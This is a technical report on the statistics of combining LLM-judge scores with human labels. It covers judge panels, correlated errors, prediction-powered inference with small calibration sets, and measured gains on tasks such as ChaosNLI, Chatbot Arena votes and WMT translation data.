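A team might also have several models grade each output and use the average. Suppose m judges each have a correlation r with human labels, and any two of them have a correlation c with each other.

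If every judge's scores have a variance of 1, averaging them leaves their covariance with the human labels unchanged. The variance of the average is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of robust judge panels, uses the same expression. The squared correlation between the panel and the human labels is therefore:

**panel ρ² = m × r² / (1 + (m − 1)c)**

As m grows, this approaches r²/c. The table shows the maximum gain when r is 0.6:

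| Judges | c = 0.36 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 6.06 | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| unlimited | no limit | 2.50 | 1.82 |

In the first column, c equals r², which is the case when judges are related only through the human label. Their mistakes are then independent and average out. At c = 0.6, two extra judges raise the gain by 0.40, and the next six add only 0.31. The gain at this c cannot exceed 2.5, however many judges are added.

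Judges can have a c above r² without sharing mistakes. If each judge departs independently from the average human verdict, noise in the human labels lowers r but leaves c unchanged. With γ = 0.67, such judges could also have r = c = 0.6. The limit of 2.5 would then be (1 + γ)/γ, the limit for a perfect judge, and better human labels would raise the gain. If the judges shared mistakes, the team would need different judges instead.

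An equally weighted average of judges can also be worse than the best single judge. Suppose one judge has a correlation of 0.6 with human labels, another has 0.3, and the two judges correlate at 0.6. The first judge alone has a ρ² of 0.36, but the average of the two has only 0.25. With the best regression weights, ρ² is 0.37, so the second judge adds almost nothing.

### How correlated real judges are

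*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared mistakes in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. It used four tests of 1,000 items each. Three came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. In two of these, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, it chooses the more plausible explanation for a pair of events. The fourth test used RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two answers.

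Kohli recorded whether each judge was wrong on each item and calculated the average correlation between the judges' errors. A formula from survey sampling then turns this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) × average error correlation)

| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI-MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
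| ChaosNLI-SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| ChaosNLI-AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Five judges provided 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes, and at this level of correlation no panel could exceed about 2.6 effective votes.

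Hard items explain only part of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

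The comparison with the best single judge slightly favors that judge, because a team needs reference labels to identify it. But a team with a calibration set has those labels, and it should check whether its panel correlates more strongly with them than the panel's best member does.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, used a panel of 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more independent information than a new prompt.

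*RoPoLL* measured the correlation between the scores of 13 judges, c in the panel formula. It was 0.49 on two versions of HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings and preferences, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, whose reference labels come from GPT-4. Replacing a single judge with an unlimited panel could therefore multiply ρ² by about 2.0 on HelpSteer and 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

### Effective votes are not effective human labels

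Kohli uses n_eff for effective votes, while this report uses it for effective human labels, and the two quantities are largely unrelated. The number of effective votes is the number of judges with independent errors that would be as informative as the panel, and it doesn't depend on how accurate those judges are.

To see the difference, take nine judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, a pass rate of 50% and an error correlation of 0.375, close to the value that Kohli found on MNLI. The panel always has 2.25 effective votes:

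| Accuracy of each judge | Effective votes | Maximum gain, one judge | Maximum gain, nine judges | 200 human labels become at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 219 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.56 | 2.27 | 453 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 2.78 | 5.00 | 1,000 |

The middle row is the earlier example with r = c = 0.6, and its gain just happens to be close to its number of effective votes. With weak judges, the same 2.25 effective votes are worth only 19 extra human labels.

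Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tests. By Kohli's formula, the panels had only 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. They also used a measure that sounds even more like effective human labels, the number of randomly chosen people per item whose answers would match the spread of the 100 human answers as closely as the panel's did. The results were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

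A second measure, based on how varied the judges' differences from the human answers were, gave equivalents of 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people. The same panel can therefore have quite different human-equivalent sizes, depending on the measure.

A panel can be biased just as a single judge can, so a panel worth 2.3 people per item does not provide 2,300 human labels over 1,000 items. On MNLI, constant bias made up 11% of the panel's squared error. Once a calibration set has corrected for this bias, the panel's value depends on its ρ². Li and colleagues say their figures are not general rates for replacing humans.

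Li and colleagues' results suggest how to choose a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. In all eight cases, across the three tests and a set of toxicity ratings, some replacement improved both accuracy and variety. When they chose replacements for variety, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new members ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. Removing strong models that made the same mistakes as the others helped more than adding another strong one. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they tested the panels on the same items they had used to choose them.

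Selecting judges in this way also uses up human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out more generally that a larger pool of judges can add information but takes labels to calibrate and validate. With only 200 labels, a simple average of a few judges chosen in advance is probably safer than separate weights for nine judges.

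## Simulations of small calibration sets

The formula for n_eff assumes that the calibration set is large and the best weight λ is known. Many teams have only 15 to 100 human labels and must estimate λ from them. In simulations at these sizes, the formula is still about right on average, but in unfavourable cases the gain can be much smaller than it predicts, and confidence intervals are often too narrow.

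### The cost of estimating the weight

With few labels, the covariance between judge scores and human labels in the calibration set can be far from its true value. The estimated weight λ is then too high or too low, which adds noise to the final estimate. Even if a judge's scores are pure noise, the estimated λ will almost never be exactly zero.

Statisticians worked out this penalty for control variates. Suppose that scores and labels follow a normal distribution and that the team has judged so many items that it effectively knows the judge's mean. If λ is the ordinary regression slope in the calibration set, then:

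variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

The last factor is the penalty, which is 8% at n = 15 and 1% at n = 100. The estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if (1 − ρ²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3) is below 1, which simplifies to:

**ρ² > 1/(n − 2)**

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, derive the same threshold for PPI++ and point out that it matches a 1981 result by Lavenberg and Welch on control variates. Their variance formula is slightly different, because PPI++ divides the covariance by the variance of the judge scores in the whole pool, not just in the calibration set:

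variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1))

The table shows the gain from both versions with unlimited judge scores, for the team's judge (ρ² = 0.385) and a very good one (ρ² = 0.9).

| Human labels | Lowest useful ρ | Team's judge, PPI++ weight | Team's judge, regression slope | Good judge, PPI++ weight | Good judge, regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
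| 20 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 1.57 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 10 | 10 |

The threshold is low, so most usable judges pass it even with 15 labels, but much of the gain can still be lost. With 20 labels and a very good judge, the PPI++ weight gives only half the gain that the large-sample formula predicts. The regression slope avoids most of this loss because it divides the covariance of judge and human scores by the judge's variance in the same calibration set. When the scores nearly match, these two quantities vary together from one calibration set to the next, so the chance variation cancels in the ratio. It doesn't cancel when the covariance is divided by the judge's variance over the whole pool.

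A small pool of unlabelled items raises the threshold because the judge's variance is then also uncertain. For normal data, Mani and colleagues show that ρ² must exceed 1/(n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1)) for the judge to be useful. With 15 labelled items, the lowest useful ρ rises from 0.28 with a very large unlabelled pool to 0.45 with 15 unlabelled items. At the team's ratio of 24 unlabelled items per label, the increase is negligible.

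### Pass/fail labels need more data

Real labels are rarely normal, but Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for any kind of score, provided that the team uses cross-fitting, which means splitting the calibration set in half, estimating λ on each half, applying it to the other half and averaging the two results. Each λ is then estimated from only n/2 labels, so the threshold for normal data rises to ρ² > 1/(n/2 − 2).

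For the team's judge, the exact formula gives a gain of 1.38 with 20 labels and 1.53 with 50, so cross-fitting reduces the gain only slightly. Small calibration sets are a much bigger problem when failures are rare. The earlier judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a ρ of 0.35 when the model it grades passes 98% of the time. The rule for normal data suggests that this judge should start to help at just over 20 labels, but the exact formula gives a break-even point of about 120. With 50 labels, the gain is 0.85, so using the judge makes them worth only about 43.

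Fifty outputs from this model contain one failure on average. The estimated weight therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes any failures and whether the judge catches them.

An experiment by Mani and colleagues also shows that the rule for normal data can underestimate how many labels PPI++ needs. They drew small samples from a dataset of AlphaFold protein-structure predictions, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. By the rule, PPI++ should beat the labels alone from n = 4, or n = 8 with cross-fitting. In the experiment, it needed about 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting.

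### Why the intervals are too narrow

PPI++ picks the λ with the lowest estimated variance. If the standard error is then calculated from the same labels as though λ had been fixed in advance, it is too small. Mani and colleagues prove that the estimated variance is always below that of the human-only estimate, even when using the judge has made the estimate worse.

For normal data, the expected value of the reported variance is too low by twice the penalty:

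expected reported variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ² − (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1))

With 20 labels, the team's judge would appear to give a gain of about 1.84. The large-sample formula gives 1.63 and the true gain is 1.45. The confidence interval would be about 11% too narrow.

Better judges make this worse, because the same error is a larger share of a smaller variance. In the AlphaFold experiment, ordinary PPI++ intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, clearly less often than cross-fitted or human-only intervals. The normal-data formulas predict roughly the same coverage for a nominal 95% interval.

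Using the same labels twice also causes a small bias. For the team's judge, the bias is 0.64 × (2 × 0.66 − 1)/n, or 1 percentage point at n = 20, which hardly matters when the standard error is about 9 points.

The normal approximation is a separate problem. With 15 labels, a 95% interval must extend 2.14 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, even if the data are normal, because the variance is also estimated. For pass/fail data, the approximation can be badly wrong. Arawjo simulated pass rates from 2% to 98% without a judge and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100.

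A small calibration set can also make a judge look perfect. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a 46% chance of agreeing with all of 15 human labels, and a 21% chance with 30. When that happens, PPI treats the judge's scores as human labels. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false pass and one invented false fail to the labelled set for each condition, so that the correction allows for some disagreement. Anyone who does this should disclose it.

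### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo's open-source Python package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests, including t-tests and rank tests. To measure the gain, he simulated pools of 1,000 judged items, of which humans had labelled between 15 and 200. He varied:

- the judge's quality, with six levels of ρ²
- the size of the true difference between two groups, from 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations
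- the judge's errors, which either followed a normal distribution or were mostly small with occasional very large ones

He ran each combination 500 times with pass/fail, continuous and five-point scores. He measured the gain by the power of the tests rather than by variance.

| ρ² | Formula, over the range of label counts | Simulated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 to 1.25 | As low as 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 1.47 to 1.65 | Average 1.57, lowest 1.36 |
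| 0.6 | 1.9 to 2.4 | About 2.3 |

The formula gives averages of 1.59 at ρ² = 0.4 and 2.27 at ρ² = 0.6 over the eight label counts that Arawjo used, both very close to the simulations. It therefore predicts the average gain well even with small calibration sets. The gain can be smaller in the worst cases, especially with weak judges. At ρ² = 0.2, more than two-thirds of the judge's already small benefit can disappear.

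These results apply to evalstats' version of PPI++, which stabilizes the weight, so plain PPI++ may do worse with few labels. Arawjo also notes that his way of converting power into labels slightly overstates the gain for good judges on pass/fail and five-point scores.

### Which recommendations are findings

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The gains at these levels are simulation results, but whether a gain of about 1.5 justifies the effort and expense is a judgement, and 0.4 is not a special value. The kappa threshold also follows the conventional boundary for "substantial agreement".

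The right threshold depends on how much the extra labels are worth. In Arawjo's example of 30 human labels in a pool of 300 judged items, the judge adds the equivalent of only about 17 labels at ρ² = 0.4. At five minutes per label, the team could collect 17 more in under an hour and a half, probably less time than building and checking a judge would take. The same proportional gain on 500 labels would save days.

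Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and evalstats does not report results below 15. Some evidence supports the minimum of 15. In Arawjo's simulations, controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at 15 labels, and Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when labels are scarce. But Arawjo describes the link between this minimum and his simulations as loose, and says he needed a cutoff somewhere. The target of 30 is also best read as a convention, since 50 labels can be too few for one judge while 20 are enough for another, as the example with rare failures shows.

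### Why high agreement can produce more false positives

Tests on raw judge scores can produce many false positives, and Arawjo found that the risk can be greatest when agreement is high. On five-point scores, the false-positive rate peaked at a quadratic-weighted kappa of about 0.8 to 0.9 and returned to the normal 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, it rose steadily with the Pearson correlation.

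A less noisy judge can produce more false positives, because noise makes the judge's bias harder to detect. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge scores model A's answers 0.3 standard deviations too high. A researcher compares 100 answers from each model, using a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. If the judge is very noisy, with a ρ² of 0.2 within each model, the actual rate is about 16%. If ρ² is 0.9, the rate rises to about 52%.

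A bias of this size has little effect on agreement statistics. It doesn't change the correlation, and if the judge's only error were to add 0.3 standard deviations to every score for model A, its weighted kappa on that model would still be 0.96.

Pass/fail verdicts are different because a judge can be biased only by making errors, and errors reduce kappa. A higher kappa lowered the risk in the simulations, but there were still about 37% false positives at a kappa of 0.81.

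Arawjo gives an example in which six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average of the six judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on 30 essays per topic, but its raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. After the PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When he repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays to label, the corrected difference was significant in 5% of the repeats.

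The corrected tests also kept false positives low in a much larger simulation, with more than 2,000 combinations of judge bias, noise and sample size for each test. Their false positive rates averaged 4.4% to 5.3%, compared with 15% to 17% for tests on the raw scores.

### Making the estimate more stable

One remedy is to shrink the estimated weight towards a fixed value. In Arawjo's simulations, shrinking towards 1 did harm when the judge was poor, while shrinking towards 0 wasted information from good judges. He therefore lets the labels choose the target. The software draws 800 new samples from the calibration set, with replacement, and calculates λ for each. The target τ is the share of these weights that are at least 0.5. The final weight is:

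λ = w × (estimated λ) + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n/(n + 20)

With 30 labels, w is 0.6. If the estimated λ is 0.62 and 80% of the resampled weights are at least 0.5, the final weight is 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.69. The software also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. This reduces power by a few percentage points when the judge is very good.

Cross-fitting removes the bias and gives intervals with more accurate coverage, but it estimates each weight from half as many labels. When Arawjo compared it with his own method, cross-fitting kept the false positive rate slightly closer to 5% if humans had labelled a random sample. It also gave wider intervals and was much less robust when the labelled items were not random.

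Eyre and Madras relate PPI++ to ordinary least squares regression, which also has high variance in small samples. They propose two versions of PPI++ that use more robust regression methods and reduce the variance further when labels are few.

A team with good evidence from earlier work can avoid the problem by fixing the weight in advance. If it set λ to 0.5 for the judge in the running example, the gain with unlimited judge scores would be 1.58 at any number of labels, even though 0.5 is not the best weight. Estimating the weight from 20 labels gives only about 1.45. But the judge may be worse than expected, and a weight of 0.5 does harm if the best weight is below 0.25. In an example by Mani and colleagues with a range of plausible judges, no method was best across the whole range at 20 labels, but cross-fitted PPI++ was at 50.

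The bootstrap calculates intervals by resampling the data, without assuming a normal distribution. Arawjo advises against it for small samples. In his simulations of pass/fail data without a judge, standard bootstrap intervals did about as badly as normal ones, with 69% coverage at 15 items and 91% at 100. If a sample of 15 contains no failures, every resample also contains none, and the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which stays sensible at pass rates near 0% or 100%, had about 95% coverage at every sample size. For pass rates, evalstats uses a PPI-corrected version of the Wilson interval.

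### How uncertain a measured gain is

A team also has to estimate ρ² from its calibration set. Suppose it has 50 labels and finds a correlation of 0.7, which implies a maximum gain of 1.96. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval:

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is 0.867 with a standard error of 0.146, so its 95% interval is 0.581 to 1.153. This corresponds to a correlation between 0.52 and 0.82 and a maximum gain between 1.4 and 3.0, so the judge might barely be worth using or might triple the effective number of human labels.

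This calculation assumes independent items and a joint normal distribution for judge and human scores. Pass/fail verdicts violate the second assumption and usually make the uncertainty larger. If the judge and the human both pass half of the outputs, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n × (1 − ρ²)).

| Human labels | Maximum gain at observed ρ = 0.7, normal scores | Same, pass/fail with 50% pass rates |
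|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.1 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 6.4 |
| 30 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| 50 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

The team's own estimate of ρ is also uncertain, even with 200 labels. Given the team's actual pass rates, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.72, so n_eff, estimated at 317, could be anywhere from about 260 to 400.

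Strict cutoffs for ρ² are hard to apply with so few labels. With 15 labels and normally distributed scores, a judge uncorrelated with humans will have an estimated ρ² above 0.2 nearly one time in ten. If a team tries several judges on the same few labels and keeps the one with the highest estimated ρ², its reported gain will probably be too high.

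## Gains measured when humans label a random sample

The formula converts a judge's correlation into a number of human labels, but only experiments can show what correlations real judges reach. In the studies below, the gain when humans label a random sample ranges from almost nothing to a factor of about 1.6.

### How researchers measure the gain

In most studies, researchers start with a dataset that humans have labelled completely and treat the average of all the labels as the true value. They then pick n items at random, hide the other labels, and calculate two estimates, one from the n labels alone and one from the same labels plus the judge scores. They repeat this many times, usually 1,000, then compare the errors of the two estimates and check how often each estimate's confidence interval contains the true value.

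This design guarantees that the labelled items are a random sample, which a team in production has to arrange for itself. The measured gain also depends on whether the researchers compare errors against the dataset's own average or compare interval widths. In the R-Judge experiment from the first section, Martinon and colleagues used 100 expert labels from 568 agent conversations and hid the other 468. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the experts was 0.59. If the goal is to estimate the average of those 568 conversations, the ratio of errors is 1.53 after the finite-population correction from the second section. If the goal is to estimate the risk rate in a wider population, the ratio is only 1.40. Interval widths calculated in the usual way correspond to the wider population.

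Small gains are also hard to detect. A mean squared error estimated from 1,000 repetitions has a random error of about 4.5%, which is larger than some of the gains below. Researchers can still detect such gains if they calculate both estimates from the same random samples, because much of the random variation then cancels.

### Results from real judges

In an early paper, *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau and colleagues (2024) reported that their methods increased the effective sample size by up to 50% in experiments with GPT-4. That was the best case, and a gain that large requires a ρ² of at least one-third.

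*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) estimated how often users preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview to other chatbots, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six translation datasets. The table compares their results with those of the R-Judge experiment and Divekar's study of product search. A dagger (†) marks figures calculated from the published numbers.

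| Task and source | Judge | n | N | ρ² | Reported result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rate of AI agents (Martinon and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 468 | 0.35† | 90% interval narrows from 0.164 to 0.137 | 1.43 |
| Quality of a product-search ranking (Divekar) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 | 60,000 | 0.38† | Standard error falls from 4.45 to 3.50 | 1.6† |
| Win rate of a chatbot (Xu and Sun) | GPT-5.2 | 100 to 500 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 0.03† | Slightly lower error with PPI++ | 1.02 to 1.03† |
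| Difference between two translation systems (Gao and colleagues) | Best metric on each dataset | Any | Unlimited | 0.09 to 0.19 | 9% to 19% fewer labels | 1.10 to 1.23† |
| Same | GEMBA, which prompts a language model | Any | Unlimited | 0.06 to 0.09 | 6% to 9% fewer labels | 1.07 to 1.10† |
| Same | BLEU | Any | Unlimited | 0.003 to 0.04 | 0.3% to 4% fewer labels | 1.00 to 1.04† |

The chatbot's gain is the formula's prediction, because Xu and Sun show their errors only in a chart. All the gains are below 2, as was GPT-4's on MT-Bench.

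### How well the formula predicts these gains

The R-Judge experiment is the clearest test, because it provides both a correlation and a measured gain. With ρ = 0.59 and 4.68 unlabelled conversations per label, the formula predicts that 100 expert labels will be worth 140. The measured interval widths correspond to 143. The difference may be rounding, or it may come from using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the interval. For normal data, this reuse alone would raise the apparent gain from 1.40 to about 1.43. The tuned intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

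Tuning the weight mattered a great deal here, because basic PPI, which does not tune it, would have made the 100 labels worth only about 102. Given how often the judge and the experts each found a risk, a correlation of 0.59 implies that the judge caught about 92% of the risky conversations but also flagged 36% of the safe ones.

The limited pool also reduced the gain. With unlimited judge scores, the 100 labels would have been worth 153 instead of 140. Pool size made almost no difference in the product-search study, which had 2,000 unlabelled queries for each labelled one.

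Gao and colleagues tested the formula differently. For each pair of translation systems, they found the smallest number of human labels that gave a test 80% power, with and without each metric. They then added up the labels each metric saved. Across metrics, this total had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the metric's average ρ² on the six datasets.

This shows that metrics with a higher ρ² save more labels, but not that a predicted saving of 15% is always 15% in practice. The totals depend heavily on which systems are compared. Pairs that differ greatly in quality need few labels even without a metric, so most of the possible savings come from pairs of nearly equal quality.

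### The product-search result and its use in production

Divekar's gain of 1.6 implies a ρ² of about 0.38. This ρ² is calculated from the gain using the formula, so it can't test the formula, and 30 labels give an imprecise estimate of a correlation. If the result came from a single set of 30 queries, Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.8 for the maximum gain.

The reported standard error may also be too small. If the same 30 labels were used to set the weight, the normal-data formulas in the previous section suggest a true gain of about 1.4, so the judge would have added the equivalent of about 12 labels rather than 18.

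Divekar and Majumder's method, PRECISE, later went into production with 100 human labels, and an A/B test followed. With the same correlation and a large pool, 100 labels would be worth about 160. An A/B test compares how randomly chosen users behave with different versions of a product, so it can show whether the version with the better estimated ranking also does better with users, but it can't confirm the figure of 160.

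Agreement between the two would be good evidence that the evaluation measured something useful. But the team might have chosen the same version from the 100 labels alone, and a random choice between two versions is right half the time. To measure the gain in production, the team would need to draw many random sets of 100 queries from a larger labelled set and compare the estimates with and without the judge.

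### Why 72% agreement gave almost no gain

Xu and Sun used a public dataset of Chatbot Arena user votes, which had 39,716 comparisons between 70 models after ties were removed. GPT-5.2 read each prompt and both answers, then chose the one it judged better. It agreed with the users 68.34% of the time. If each side won half of the comparisons and the judge's errors were symmetric, this agreement rate would give a ρ of 0.37 and a maximum gain of 1.16.

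But the experiment estimated the win rate of only one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, from its 5,360 comparisons. The judge's agreement on these was higher, at 72.05%, yet the correlation was only 0.18:

| Basis of the calculation | ρ² | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 68.34% agreement on all comparisons, assuming balanced wins and symmetric errors | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| 72.05% agreement on the model's own comparisons, same assumptions | 0.19 | 1.24 |
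| Measured correlation on the model's own comparisons | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The assumptions fail because GPT-4-1106-Preview won 76% of its comparisons. A judge that always chose it would have agreed with users 76% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 did. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 chose GPT-4-1106-Preview about 81% of the time and recognized only about a third of that model's losses. As a result, 100 human labels were worth at most 103. With basic PPI and 1,000 unlabelled comparisons, they would have been worth about 62.

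The same judge allowed a larger gain when the wins were balanced. In the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a similar agreement rate implied a maximum of roughly 1.28.

The R-Judge task had a balanced pass rate and a more predictable label. Its experts decided whether an agent had created a security risk, whereas the chatbot votes recorded which answer a particular user liked. The judge agreed with the experts about 79% of the time, only 7 points more than GPT-5.2 agreed with the users, but its ρ² was about ten times as high.

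### Ignoring the judge on some items

Xu and Sun proposed filtered PPI to get more from a weak judge. The method uses the judge's scores only where they are likely to be informative and sets the others to zero. It applies the same filter to labelled and unlabelled items, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed filter.

In one example, the prediction is positively related to the true value in one half of the data and negatively related in the other half. The correlation over the whole dataset is zero, so PPI++ gives no gain. Using the predictions only in the first half raises ρ² to 0.16 if the labels have no noise, which allows a maximum gain of a factor of 1.19.

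In the chatbot experiment, a classifier read the prompt and the two answers and predicted whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the user. One version used word frequencies, and the other used a language model's numerical representation of the text. With either version, filtered PPI had clearly lower errors than PPI++ for every combination of n and N.

This doesn't contradict the proof that tuned PPI is optimal for pass/fail data, because the proof doesn't use the text of the items. However, filtered PPI may have had more human labels than the methods it beat. Its classifier needs to learn from comparisons where the user's choice is known, and Xu and Sun don't say whether they used votes outside the n labelled comparisons.

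If the classifier learned from only the n labels, the improvement at n = 100 would be surprising, because the word-frequency version could use up to 500 features for the prompts and 2,000 for the responses, far more than 100 votes can support. A fair test would count the classifier's training labels toward n and let the other methods use them too.

### Comparing translation systems

The six translation datasets come from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and each has human scores for between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts. Annotators marked errors in some datasets and gave overall ratings in others. Gao and colleagues estimated the difference in average human score between two systems that had translated the same texts. For each metric, they squared the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores, then averaged over all pairs of systems.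 With a large pool of unlabelled texts, this average is the share of human labels that the metric saves.

The next table shows the metric that saved the most labels on each dataset. The gains follow from the published correlations. The last column shows how many times more labels per system evaluators would need if they used no metric and the two systems translated different texts.

| Dataset | Best metric | Gain when comparing two systems | Gain when scoring one system | Benefit of using the same texts |
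|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 1.18 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 1.16 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 2.3 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.2 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.6 |

These metrics are more useful for scoring one system than the overall results suggest. On the Chinese–English data, COMET-22 could add 47% to the effective sample size when scoring one system, but only 10% when comparing two. A metric can partly predict which texts are hard to translate, but this helps less in a comparison because both systems share much of the difficulty, so it cancels out. On the English–Chinese data, however, the best metric predicted differences between systems slightly better than individual scores.

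On four of the datasets, using the same texts for both systems saved many more labels than the best metric did. Metrics slightly reduced the advantage of using the same texts, because they helped more when the two systems had different texts. But the same-text design still had lower variance for at least 92% of metric and system-pair combinations on every dataset.

The experiments also used a pool of only 800 unlabelled texts. This limit made almost no difference with 20 labelled texts, but with 200 it lowered the best gain on the English–Chinese data from 1.23 to 1.17.

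A metric's system-level correlation was a poor guide to its gain. On the Japanese–English data, XLsim had the highest system-level correlation with human scores, at 0.987, but ranked 19th of 35 metrics by labels saved. BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.942 and would have saved only 1.6% of the labels.

A low gain is still better than relying on the judge alone, as the results for GEMBA show. Intervals from its raw scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined its scores with human labels contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

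### False positives in small comparisons

A study can also overstate the gain if its test finds too many differences. Gao and colleagues checked this by simulating two equally good systems, with 800 unlabelled items and a one-sided test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. The table shows the results with 20 human labels:

| Correlation between human and metric differences | Distribution of the differences | False positives, usual PPI++ test | False positives, permutation test |
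|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Normal | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | Many extreme values | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| 0.7 | Normal | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | Many extreme values | 12.3% | 4.9% |

The equivalent test on human labels alone had a false-positive rate of at most 5.9% in every simulation. When the PPI++ test used the true variances and covariance, its false-positive rate on normal data returned to about 5%. The problem therefore came mainly from estimating those quantities with 20 labels, as expected from the previous section.

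The permutation test avoids most of this problem. If two systems are equally good and the differences between them are symmetric, swapping the systems' names on any item should make no difference. The test first subtracts the metric's average difference so that a biased metric doesn't distort the result. It then swaps names at random 1,000 times, recalculates the weight and the estimate each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

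The usual test had more power on the translation data, especially with few labels. Some of that extra power may come from its higher false-positive rate, so researchers who measure the gain by power should first check that both tests have the same false-positive rate.

### Whether newer judges have raised ρ²

Comparing an old judge on one task with a new judge on another says little about progress. The translation data allow a better comparison, because Gao and colleagues tested several generations of metrics against the same human scores. This table gives the average ρ² for differences between systems on the 2022 datasets:

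| Metric | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| BERTScore | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| COMET-20 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| COMET-22 | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.093 |

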